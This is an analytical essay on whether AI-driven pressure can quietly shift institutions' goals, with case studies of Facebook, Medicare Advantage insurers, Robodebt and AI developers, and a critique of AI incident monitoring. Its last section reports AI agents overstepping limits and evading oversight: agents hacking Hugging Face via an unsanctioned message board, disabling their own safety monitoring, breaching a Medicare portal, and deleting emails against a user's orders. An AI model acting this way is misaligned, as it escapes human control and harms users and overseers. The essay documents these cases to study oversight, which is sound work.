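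The Anthropic study of expertise provides better support because it measures results. Experts' prompts led to about 12 agent actions, compared with five for novices. When a session ran into trouble, experts still reached a verified success 15 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for novices. Novices also gave up far more often. However, Claude rated people's expertise from transcripts, partly by whether they corrected it or it corrected them. Someone good at rescuing a session may therefore be more likely to count as an expert.

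The optimistic and pessimistic accounts can both be right, because they describe different kinds of work. Supervising by results works well in software, where a failed test quickly reveals the problem. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that this may not hold in fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it. In a benefits office, a wrongful refusal looks like any other closed file unless the claimant appeals, so even an experienced caseworker who watches only the results might miss it.

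### Why a low override rate proves little

Managers often want a simple number that shows whether human review works, and the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, is easy to collect. The trouble is that it depends on both the reviewer and the quality of the recommendations. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 recommendations:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
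| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 5 |
| Overrides | 10 | 4 |
| Errors caught | 8 | 4 |
| Override rate | 1% | 0.4% |
| Catch rate | 16% | 80% |
| Errors that get through | 42 | 1 |

Office A's reviewer misses 42 of the 50 errors and also rejects two good recommendations. Office B's reviewer has a lower override rate because there is less to correct. A manager who looks only at override rates might therefore think that office A's reviewer is more than twice as vigilant. The catch rate, or the share of errors caught, shows the difference between the reviewers, but a manager can't calculate it without knowing how many errors there were.

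A manager can solve this by planting known errors. Suppose the manager adds 50 wrong recommendations to each office's normal work. If the reviewers perform as before, A's will catch about eight and B's about 40. Chance could shift these numbers, but the likely ranges for the catch rates are roughly 8 to 29 percent for A and 67 to 89 percent for B, so the manager can easily tell the two offices apart.

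The manager can then estimate the number of real errors by dividing the number caught by the catch rate, which gives 8 ÷ 0.16 = 50 for A and 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 for B. Someone still has to confirm which of the reviewers' ordinary overrides were correct.

Testing reviewers with planted errors works only if those errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. Reviewers will look better than they are if the planted errors are obvious or if they know when to expect a test. The manager also has to make sure that a planted error harms nobody if reviewers miss it. In Anthropic's test, researchers changed only the text of the request, so approving it never ran the dangerous command. A benefits office would need to remove its planted refusals before sending any letters.

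### Single decisions and the aims behind them

A poor catch rate doesn't prove that an institution's goals have changed. If the 42 errors that get through in office A are split evenly between wrongful refusals and wrongful payments, the office is doing its job badly but isn't pursuing a new aim. If 40 are refusals and two are payments, almost all of them save money at claimants' expense, and managers who learn this and leave it alone may have come to accept that as an aim.

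A high catch rate doesn't prove that the agency's goals have stayed the same, either. The invented agency's refusals of incomplete applications may be lawful, and a careful reviewer could correctly approve thousands of them while the agency stops helping people complete their forms. Planted errors wouldn't reveal this change if the agency wrote them to match its current guidance. The agency would do better to have outsiders write the test cases from its founding law, including some where the right response is to help the claimant before deciding.

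An audit by Obermeyer and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, provides a real example of an aim hidden behind many decisions. A commercial algorithm that helped choose patients for extra medical care used past spending as a stand-in for illness. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on others who are equally ill, the algorithm chose too few of them. In a simulation, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised the share of chosen patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The algorithm did what its developers had trained it to do, so checking its scores one patient at a time would not have revealed the problem. The researchers found it by comparing records for 49,618 patients.

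Almost all the evidence on human approval concerns single decisions or conversations. The doctors in Qazi's trial all wanted the right diagnosis, and the trial measured how often bad advice stopped them from reaching it. Sharma and colleagues came closer to studying aims, because they looked for people who let an AI make their value judgments. They found no confirmed case of someone adopting a judgment that conflicted with their own values, but they could recognise such a case only if the person expressed something like regret in the same conversation. None of these researchers followed an institution's approvals for years to see whether, taken together, they still served its official goals.

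## Has this already happened anywhere?

No known case clearly meets all four conditions for a goal shift. The closest cases are some European political parties that told Facebook they had changed their policy positions because of its ranking software. American health insurers, Australia's welfare system and several AI developers have also changed what they do, but either people in authority seem to have chosen the change or it is doubtful that AI caused it.

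### Political parties and publishers on Facebook

Software ranks the posts in each user's Facebook News Feed, partly by predicting how people will react to them. In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the ranking would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. He said the aim was to improve users' well-being, and that he expected them to spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal company documents, describes another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

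Under the company's internal points system, a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five, and a substantial comment 30. If a party posted a plan for bus routes that got 500 likes and nothing else, the post would score 500 points. If it posted an attack on a rival that got 50 likes and 20 substantial comments, most of them angry, that post would score 50 + 20 × 30 = 650 points, before adjustments for how well the people commenting know each other.

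In April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote an internal report on what political parties had told the company. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative because of Facebook's new ranking. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They claimed to avoid such attacks, but admitted that "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India. According to the company's documents, some European parties also said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

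A change of tone would not be a goal shift, since an angry post can serve the same programme as a polite one. A change in policy positions is more serious because positions are much closer to a party's purpose. But Hagey and Horwitz name no party or position, and a party embarrassed by its own campaigning has a reason to blame an American company. The April 2019 report came only 15 months after the ranking changed, which is too soon to show a lasting change. Comparing the parties' manifestos and votes over a decade would be a better test than asking their staff.

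The ranking was probably one cause of the nastier posts, because the Polish team gave it as the reason and the points system rewarded what the team started doing. It is harder to say how much it mattered. Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. A company statement in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* said the aim was to improve people's experience with posts that inspire interaction. Stone's point about divisions is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why one party's staff reported such a quick change in their own work.

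Some of the other evidence against Facebook is weaker than it looks. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 percent over 15 months, but the count starts during the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, before Facebook changed its ranking. In the United States, researchers found that shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties in early 2019, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. The researchers thought the ranking might be a cause but couldn't be sure. The number of shares also doesn't show whether either party's aims changed.

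Party leaders kept all their formal powers, but whether anyone chose the parties' new aims depends on who made the decisions. A social media manager who posts one more attack each week because attacks do well isn't choosing what the party stands for. But if the leaders approved new positions because they were popular on Facebook, people with authority did choose them, much as politicians have long followed opinion polls. A good poll samples the whole electorate, though, while Facebook's ranking mostly reflected the people who liked to comment.

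News publishers were under similar pressure, and some had been for years. In *Isomorphism through algorithms*, Caplan and boyd (2018) studied how newsrooms adapted to earlier ranking changes between 2013 and 2016. They used the sociological theory of isomorphism, which holds that organisations tend to become more alike when they depend on the same powerful body. Some conform because they need its support, others copy those that seem to be succeeding, and employees bring in shared professional habits. When Facebook began to penalise misleading headlines in August 2014, the website Upworthy lost 46 percent of its visits from Facebook in two months. Its co-founder, Eli Pariser, then said he was moving Upworthy towards Facebook's own focus on how long readers stayed engaged.

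Pariser's change was a public decision by the person in charge, so it was not a goal shift. BuzzFeed is a closer case. In autumn 2018 its chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained in an email to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He didn't want his company to change this way, though he had an interest in getting the ranking reversed. The email shows that there was pressure, but not how far BuzzFeed gave in to it. Caplan and boyd acknowledge that some newsrooms responded less than others, and that nobody knows how much Facebook in particular changed journalists' work.

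Facebook said it made the change for users' well-being, but by the summer of 2018 its data scientists had found that many users thought their feeds had got worse. In 2020, staff proposed removing a boost for posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. Removing it for posts on health and civic matters had already reduced the spread of false content. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the removal more widely but would not launch it if it significantly reduced interactions. He had the authority to decide and knew the trade-off, so this was an authorised choice of engagement over other aims.

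People inside Facebook therefore noticed the problem within months, and the public learned the details in September 2021.

### Insurers and care after hospital

Medicare is the US government's health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. More than half of its members now belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for a fixed payment per member. The plans must cover at least what traditional Medicare covers, but an insurer that spends less on care keeps more of the payment. Insurers can save a lot on care after a hospital stay. In 2022, an average stay in a skilled nursing facility, where people recover from falls or strokes, cost traditional Medicare about $14,650, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of visits at home.

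*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, has the best figures on refusals. It draws on 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. In 2019, UnitedHealthcare initially refused 8.7 percent of requests for care after a hospital stay. In 2022, it refused 22.7 percent. For skilled nursing facilities, its refusal rate rose from 1.4 to 12.6 percent. Regulators collected only its refusal rate for all kinds of care, which barely changed, from 7.3 to 7.6 percent.

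Over the same period, UnitedHealthcare handed much of this work to naviHealth, which its parent company bought in 2020. naviHealth uses software called nH Predict to estimate how much care a patient will need, based on similar patients. One patient entered a nursing facility in June 2019, and a document apparently from this software projected a stay of 16.6 days. The patient's lawyer said that naviHealth refused further coverage on the 17th day. According to an investigation by the news site STAT, summarised in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, managers wanted staff to keep stays within 1 percent of the projected length, or about four hours for a stay of 16.6 days.

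The company denies that the software decides anything. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators can approve care but can't refuse it. They pass doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who review each patient's clinical information. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that bought naviHealth, calls nH Predict a guide to what help patients may need. By this account, the same people have kept formal control. But as Cigna's 1.2-second reviews showed, you can't tell from a doctor's sign-off how much judgment went into a refusal.

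It is also unclear whether AI caused the rise in refusals. naviHealth started some work for UnitedHealthcare's plans in July 2019, but most of the rise came in 2021 and 2022. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict played no part in decisions about who could enter a facility, but STAT reported that it did. The refusal rates measure those decisions. If the company is right, critics have been judging nH Predict, which influences how long people stay, by figures on admissions.

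The other insurers' records are inconclusive. CVS began using AI to cut spending on nursing facilities in 2021, yet its refusal rate for care after a hospital stay remained fairly stable. It also saved money by other means, requiring approval for 57.5 percent more requests for this care while its membership grew by about 40 percent. Humana's refusal rate for long-term acute care hospitals, the most expensive kind of care after a hospital stay, rose by 54 percent between 2020 and 2022, following training sessions in which Humana stressed to its reviewers how much these hospitals cost. The subcommittee couldn't establish how much software contributed to the rise.

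Better evidence about AI comes from a different UnitedHealthcare model, which sorted requests into those to approve automatically and those for staff to review. In April 2021, an internal committee learned that tests of the model had produced faster reviews and more refusals. According to the minutes, the extra refusals were justified because reviewers found evidence they had previously missed. That may be true, and the subcommittee's documents don't show that the model itself refused anyone. The internal committee tentatively approved the model the next month.

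That approval also makes it harder to call this a goal shift, because a committee with authority knew about the extra refusals. CVS made a more explicit choice in 2022, when it set aside a plan to require fewer approvals because it would have lost too much in savings. The subcommittee concluded that the insurers were intentionally targeting expensive care for profit, which would be a deliberate choice. By UnitedHealth's account, doctors are still applying Medicare's rules, so the goal hasn't changed. In a goal shift, the goal would change without anyone deciding to change it, for example if managers bought a planning tool in good faith and staff gradually came to treat its estimates as limits.

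Saving money wasn't a new aim for these plans either. As UnitedHealth notes in its memorandum, Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control costs. The stronger claim is that insurers began to save money by refusing care that Medicare's rules entitled people to. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) covers newer federal figures on refusals. Insurers refused 12 percent of requests for skilled nursing facilities, patients appealed 18 percent of those refusals, and 95 percent of the appeals succeeded. So for every 1,000 requests, insurers made roughly 98 refusals that patients never appealed.

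The share of those 98 that were also wrong may be lower than 95 percent, because people with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal. KFF, a health policy organisation, says insurers may also reverse a refusal to avoid an independent review that could hurt their quality ratings. An earlier federal audit sampled refusals from 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed, and found that 13 percent of the refused requests met Medicare's rules. That estimate is more representative, though it covers many kinds of care and predates most of UnitedHealthcare's increase.

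A lawsuit in Minnesota could produce the missing evidence. Patients and the families of some who died claim that UnitedHealth promised in its policy documents that clinical staff and doctors would decide on coverage, then used nH Predict instead. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires the company to produce documents going back to January 2017. The documents cover what nH Predict was for, the savings the company expected from buying naviHealth, and how it paid and disciplined the staff who recommend care. They would allow a comparison of UnitedHealth's practices before and after it adopted the software, which a test for a goal shift requires. The court did not rule on whether the software decides coverage.

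An answer could take a long time. The court's current schedule calls for the case to be ready for trial by December 2027 (Elkins, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). That date may slip, since in September the court extended one deadline and told both sides to propose new dates for others (*Minute Entry*, 2026). A similar case against Humana is under way in Kentucky, where a judge allowed claims of fraud and breach of contract to proceed (Bloomberg Law, *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead*, 2025). Humana has until January 2027 to argue that the case should not be a class action (US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky, *Order*, 2026).

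STAT published its first investigation in March 2023, and the Senate inquiry began two months later. By then UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate had been rising for three years, and its own committee had known for nearly two years that one of the company's models increased refusals.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic to claim money back from people on welfare. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Their yearly income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight, so the system would wrongly count $1,000 of unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights when they earned nothing. People then had to disprove these debts, sometimes with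 payslips from years earlier.

The official aim of Australia's welfare system was to pay people what the law entitled them to and recover overpayments. Under Robodebt, it also pursued hundreds of thousands of debts that nobody had proved, while ministers and senior officials kept their authority. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission into Robodebt, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in her July 2023 report.

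Robodebt doesn't meet the condition that AI-driven pressure contributed to the change. The software didn't learn from data or make predictions, and officials adopted it because the government wanted budget savings and a reputation for being tough on welfare fraud, not because refusing AI would have put them at a disadvantage. Some writers treat the case as a warning about AI, and it does show how much harm an automated system can do when an agency makes the people it accuses prove their innocence.

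It probably also fails the condition that nobody with authority chose the new aim. Ministers announced the savings in the 2015 budget and defended them for years. It is less clear whether anyone with authority chose the unlawful method. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way didn't fit the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet didn't mention averaging or the need to change the law. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, the minister responsible, allowed cabinet to be misled by not asking about this. Morrison rejects that finding. Cabinet therefore chose the savings without knowingly choosing to presume that people owed money. Someone who sees that presumption as the real change of goal could argue that cabinet never authorised it, but some of the officials who wrote the proposal knew what it involved.

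People noticed the problem early, but for almost three years they struggled to get anyone with authority to act on it. Welfare recipients were complaining publicly by the start of 2017, and that year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed its general practice. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, when it faced a case in the Federal Court, and the next year it promised to refund A$721 million.

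### AI developers under competitive pressure

The companies that build AI face strong pressure to keep up with their rivals, and several have publicly changed their commitments. In 2018, after staff protested against its work for the US military, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped both pledges in February 2025. In a blog post about the change, Google executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis pointed to a global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead in developing AI, and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security.

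Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pause developing more powerful models if its safeguards couldn't keep up with the danger. Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. It separated the steps Anthropic would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take, and added regular public reports on risk. The company reasoned that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

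OpenAI changed its structure and the wording of its mission. In October 2025 its business became a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose alongside profit. The original nonprofit kept control and about a quarter of the shares. OpenAI had argued that it needed far more capital than it had expected and that investors wanted ordinary shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions before allowing the plan to proceed.

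OpenAI's tax filing for 2023 described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024 refers only to ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's charter has defined the mission in almost the same way since 2018, and it discusses safety at length, so the word "safely" may have been dropped only to make the filing match the charter. The removal of the phrase about financial return is harder to explain this way, because it happened as the company was reorganising to attract investors.

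The companies authorised all of these changes and published their reasons for most of them, so the changes fail the fourth condition, even though competitive pressure from AI was clearly a cause in at least Google's and Anthropic's cases. The changes also mostly concern official goals. Removing a pledge against making weapons permits a company to make them but doesn't show how much of its work has shifted to weapons.

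A change that no one chose is more likely to have happened between the announcements, as teams repeatedly put off safety work to meet launch dates. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". If no one at OpenAI chose those priorities, this is a better candidate for a goal shift than the restructuring. But Leike had lost an internal argument and soon joined a competitor, and checking his claim would require years of records on how OpenAI divided its staff and computing power.

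### Why the known cases are a poor sample

Almost everything known about these institutions came from people who forced it into the open or chose to publish it. A whistleblower gave Facebook's documents to journalists. The Senate subcommittee and the Royal Commission had the power to demand records. The AI developers announced their own decisions. The AI Incident Database, a public register, includes the Journal's article on Facebook, but the Journal could hardly have written it without the leak.

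Four exposed cases can't show how common goal shifts are. Four would be known if there had been ten and people exposed 40 percent of them, or if there had been 400 and people exposed 1 percent. There may also have been no goal shifts at all.

Changes that someone chose are also more likely to come to light. Investigators and journalists look for documents proving that managers knew what they were doing, such as the memo on Zuckerberg's response to his staff or the document giving CVS's reason for keeping its approval rules. If an institution drifted without anyone deciding that it should, there may be no such document for a whistleblower to leak. Most known cases fail the fourth condition, but because of this bias, that is only weak evidence that unchosen shifts are rare.

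On the other hand, a lack of evidence shouldn't count as evidence of hidden shifts. A fairer test would choose the institutions before anyone knew how they had changed. Medicare Advantage may allow something like this, because the federal government expects to require every insurer to report refusals by type of care from 2027, including insurers that nobody has accused of wrongdoing. KFF expects those figures to be several years away. Until such studies exist, the verdicts below apply only to the cases themselves.

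| Case | Large, lasting change in goals | AI-driven pressure | Same offices in charge | Nobody chose the new goal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European parties on Facebook | Reported by parties, not confirmed | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Closest case, but unproven |
| News publishers on Facebook | Yes for some | Yes | Yes | No at Upworthy, unclear at BuzzFeed | Mostly deliberate adaptation |
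| Medicare Advantage insurers | Refusals rose at some, but saving money was an old aim | Disputed | Yes | Probably not | Unproven, with lawsuits pending |
| Robodebt | Large, but ended after about four years | No | Yes | No for the savings, disputed for the method | Not a goal shift |
| AI developers | Official commitments changed, effect on operative goals unclear | Yes | Yes | No | Authorised changes |

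## Would monitoring based on incidents miss such a change?

Incident-based monitoring, which collects and analyses reports of incidents to learn about risk, would probably miss most shifts in an institution's goals. It works best when someone notices and objects to a specific action by an AI system, and goals may shift without any such event. Still, some definitions of an incident are broad enough to cover slow changes, and researchers have found at least one lasting trend by pooling reports.

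### How a harm gets into a database

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition. If each filter let through half of the harms that reached it, only about 1.6 percent would get into the database.

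A fatal crash involving a self-driving car passes these filters easily. People see the crash, know that AI was driving, and expect an investigation. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English isn't the main language. No borrower can afford to sue, no journalist covers the story, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

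Monitoring based on incidents could fail at almost every stage in the invented benefits agency, which gradually stopped helping disabled people with their claims. A claimant who gives up on a form in 2029 doesn't know that a caseworker would have helped her in 2027. Caseworkers who remember giving that help may blame its loss on the job cuts or the target for closed cases, and they would be partly right. The agency records closed cases but not the help it no longer gives. The officials best placed to report the change also made the decisions that led to it, and each decision seemed sensible at the time.

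Anyone who did try to report the change would struggle to give the timeline that reporting frameworks require. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that the frameworks don't formally define terms such as "end date", which could mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. The agency's change has no clear start date either, since buying the software was a good decision.

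Researchers who use these databases have noticed the same bias. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and concluded that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a distinct event that someone can report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 incidents, warns that databases built on news coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Neither study could count the missing cases, so both conclusions are judgements about how the databases work.

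### What counts as an incident

An incident system would exclude even a well-documented shift in an institution's goals if the shift didn't fit its definition of an incident. The four most important definitions differ a good deal.

| System | What counts | Who supplies the reports | Where a slow change might fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | An event, circumstance or series of events in which AI leads to certain harms, or plausibly could | Software that scans the news | A "series of events" |
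| EU AI Act | An incident or malfunction that leads to certain serious harms | Providers, and in some cases organisations that use the system | Breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, some security breaches and some losses of control | A few developers of the most capable models | Almost nowhere |
| AI Incident Database | An event in which someone alleges that AI caused harm or nearly did | Volunteers, mostly using news articles | A separate category called "issues" |

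The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, defines an incident most broadly. Its phrase "series of events" could describe the benefits agency's five decisions. The definition also includes harm that AI causes indirectly, which could cover harm from a target that managers chose because the software already counted closed cases. Someone would still have to show harm. Wrongfully refusing people money might count as a violation of their rights, but giving them less help with a form might not.

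The OECD's monitor is less suited to slow changes than its definition suggests. It collects clusters of news articles about the same event and uses a language model to decide which clusters describe an incident. As Mengesha and colleagues explain, it processes articles in a four-day window, so it may treat articles published further apart as covering separate events. A scandal that emerges over several months could become several entries with no obvious connection.

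The AI Incident Database's editors call its definition of an incident "eventy". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the example of an AI "prosecutor" developed in China, which didn't qualify because it had not yet harmed anyone. The editors created a second category for such reports, called issues. An issue is a harm that someone attributes to an AI system but that "has yet to occur or be detected".

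The words "or be detected" could cover goal shifts, which are often harms that nobody has detected. If a former caseworker alleged that software was drawing the benefits agency away from its purpose, an editor could record an issue without waiting for a scandal. But the caseworker would first have to notice the change, which is the hardest part.

The database's editors also proposed a category for variants, meaning incidents that share a known case's causes and AI systems and involve similar harms. This sensibly avoids thousands of nearly identical entries, but someone who counted only the main incidents would see one case whether an agency had wrongly refused ten people or 10,000.

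European law could cover some goal shifts if they breach individual rights. The European Commission's draft guidance on the duty to report, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), quotes a definition of a serious incident that includes breaches of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. The definition also includes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment. The EU's AI Act has another category, "widespread infringement", for unlawful conduct that harm's people's collective interests. This conduct must affect people in at least two member states other than the one where it happened, so a national benefits agency's conduct would rarely qualify.

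Companies may also group several similar incidents in one report, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal. That could help an authority see a pattern. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports go to different parts of the EU system, and nobody is required to combine or publish them.

As of December 2026, this system had barely started for software like the benefits agency's. The Act lists deciding who gets public benefits as a high-risk use. The duties for the listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes. It is less clear whether the duty to report incidents has also moved, because it is in a different part of the Act. But it applies only to high-risk systems,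 so it will probably produce few reports before the other duties start. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. It requires a handful of developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. One type is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines partly by scale: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Another is a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Neither of these types covers a public agency slowly abandoning its purpose. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, is similarly narrow. Mengesha and colleagues found that no other jurisdiction required reports of AI incidents as of May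 2026.

### How much goes unreported

Hospital incident systems can miss most harm to patients, even though the harm is physical and professionals are there to see it. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the office of the inspector general at the US Department of Health and Human Services identified Medicare patients who were harmed in hospital in October 2008, then checked whether staff had reported each case. The hospitals' systems had captured about 14 percent of these cases.

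For about 62 percent of all the events, hospital administrators said that staff hadn't considered them reportable. For another 25 percent, staff normally reported such events but hadn't done so this time. Most of the unreported harm seemed a normal part of hospital life to the people who saw it, so forgetfulness and fear of blame were probably not the main problem. This is worrying for goal shifts, because an institution that changes its aims also changes what its staff consider normal.

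To test whether an AI incident database can reveal trends, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database with California's official records. The state requires companies testing autonomous vehicles on public roads to report every collision within ten days, so its records don't depend on press interest.

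The researchers borrowed a method from public health, where officials often have to judge what stage an epidemic has reached from incomplete data. They defined six phases, ranging from no known incidents, through rapid expansion, to rare incidents with effective safeguards. They then used the same rules to assign each of 85 months to a phase twice, once from each set of records. The two phases matched in 13 months, or 15.3 percent.

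Some agreement would occur even if the records had nothing to do with each other. Given how often each phase appeared, the researchers expected 9.7 percent by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far the actual agreement exceeds that figure, as a share of the most it could exceed it by:

*κ* = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. By this measure, the database gave almost no information about which phase the official records showed.

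The comparison is somewhat harsh on the database, because 46 of the 85 months could not match. The database contained no incidents in those months, while California's records never produced a month in the "no incidents" phase. In the other 39 months, the two sources agreed a third of the time. Even in those months, the database was a poor guide to the official phase, because the months in its most common remaining phase were spread almost evenly across the five phases in the official data. A statistical search also found five turning points in California's records but only three in the database, two of which coincided with official ones.

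The reports contained more information than these statistics captured. Abraham and colleagues could tell from the reports and their knowledge of the industry when the company Cruise entered the California market and when it left after an accident in October 2023. They didn't consult the official data, but they already knew the history, so their success is weak evidence that an expert could have recognised the changes as they happened.

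A collision is also much easier to record than a change in an institution's aims, because it has a time, a place and usually a damaged car. If news reports can't reliably show a trend in collisions, they will probably do worse with changes in aims.

### Could visible crises make matters worse?

A public body that spends its time responding to incidents may have less capacity to look for anything else. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that this is one way people could lose influence over their institutions. AI systems that select information to hold people's attention make short, emotional problems look more urgent than slow ones. Institutions move their money and analysts to the visible problems. Staff who could forecast slower problems leave or spend their time on emergencies, until no one is willing to pay to rebuild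 that expertise. Meanwhile, automated systems keep applying the values people built into them at the start.

A rise in incidents could quickly crowd out long-term studies. Suppose an oversight office has ten analysts who each work 45 weeks a year, for a total of 450 weeks. Each incident takes three weeks to investigate, so 100 incidents a year leave 150 weeks to study whether agencies are still doing their jobs. If incidents rise to 150, investigating them takes all 450 weeks. The long-term studies would stop without anyone deciding to end them, and the office might look busier and more useful than before.

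Sahoo's evidence is a theoretical model and a simulation, with no data from real institutions. In the simulation, human capacity falls to a point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with common safeguards, such as ways to contest automated decisions. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, so they shouldn't count as forecasts. Sahoo also makes little allowance for crises that lead people to examine a whole system. For example, complaints about individual Robodebt debts eventually helped bring about a royal commission that investigated the scheme from its origins.

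Sahoo's main remedy is to give long-term work a constitutionally protected budget that crises can't draw on. A much weaker version would help the invented office. If it reserved two of its ten analysts for long-term studies, they would keep working however many incidents came in, though the office would have to leave some incidents uninvestigated.

### What incident reporting does well

Incident reports can be worth collecting even if monitoring shouldn't rely on them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, the evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen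 Is Happening*, which analyses the break-in and incidents that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported that summer, stresses that nobody had specifically authorised the agents' actions.

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Later that month it described two more, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Such reports could help prevent a goal shift, because if agents often weakened the checks on their own work and nobody noticed, an institution could lose effective control without any official choosing that.

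Most of what people know about these cases came from the companies involved and from investigators with special access. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that developers can collect detailed records of what their systems did, while public databases mostly contain general information from the news. Disclosure can also be slow. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If a government can take three months to learn of a breach that affected it, a change that no one regards as an incident could go unnoticed for far longer.

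Researchers can also look for incidents in places that journalists don't. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, searches the social network X for screenshots and shared transcripts of AI systems misbehaving. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) describe its first results in *Scheming in the wild*. They collected about 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026, and a quick AI screening reduced these to 183,420. A more capable model scored each for evidence that an AI system had worked against its user's wishes or concealed what it was doing. After removing duplicates, they had 698 incidents. In one, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop.

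Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. More talk about misbehaving AI therefore doesn't fully explain the rise. People may have been using agents more, or posting better evidence, and many of the cases could be mistakes rather than disobedience. Most were also minor, with 516 of the 698 getting the lowest qualifying score. But the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of them, so the Observatory found many incidents that news-based monitoring had missed.

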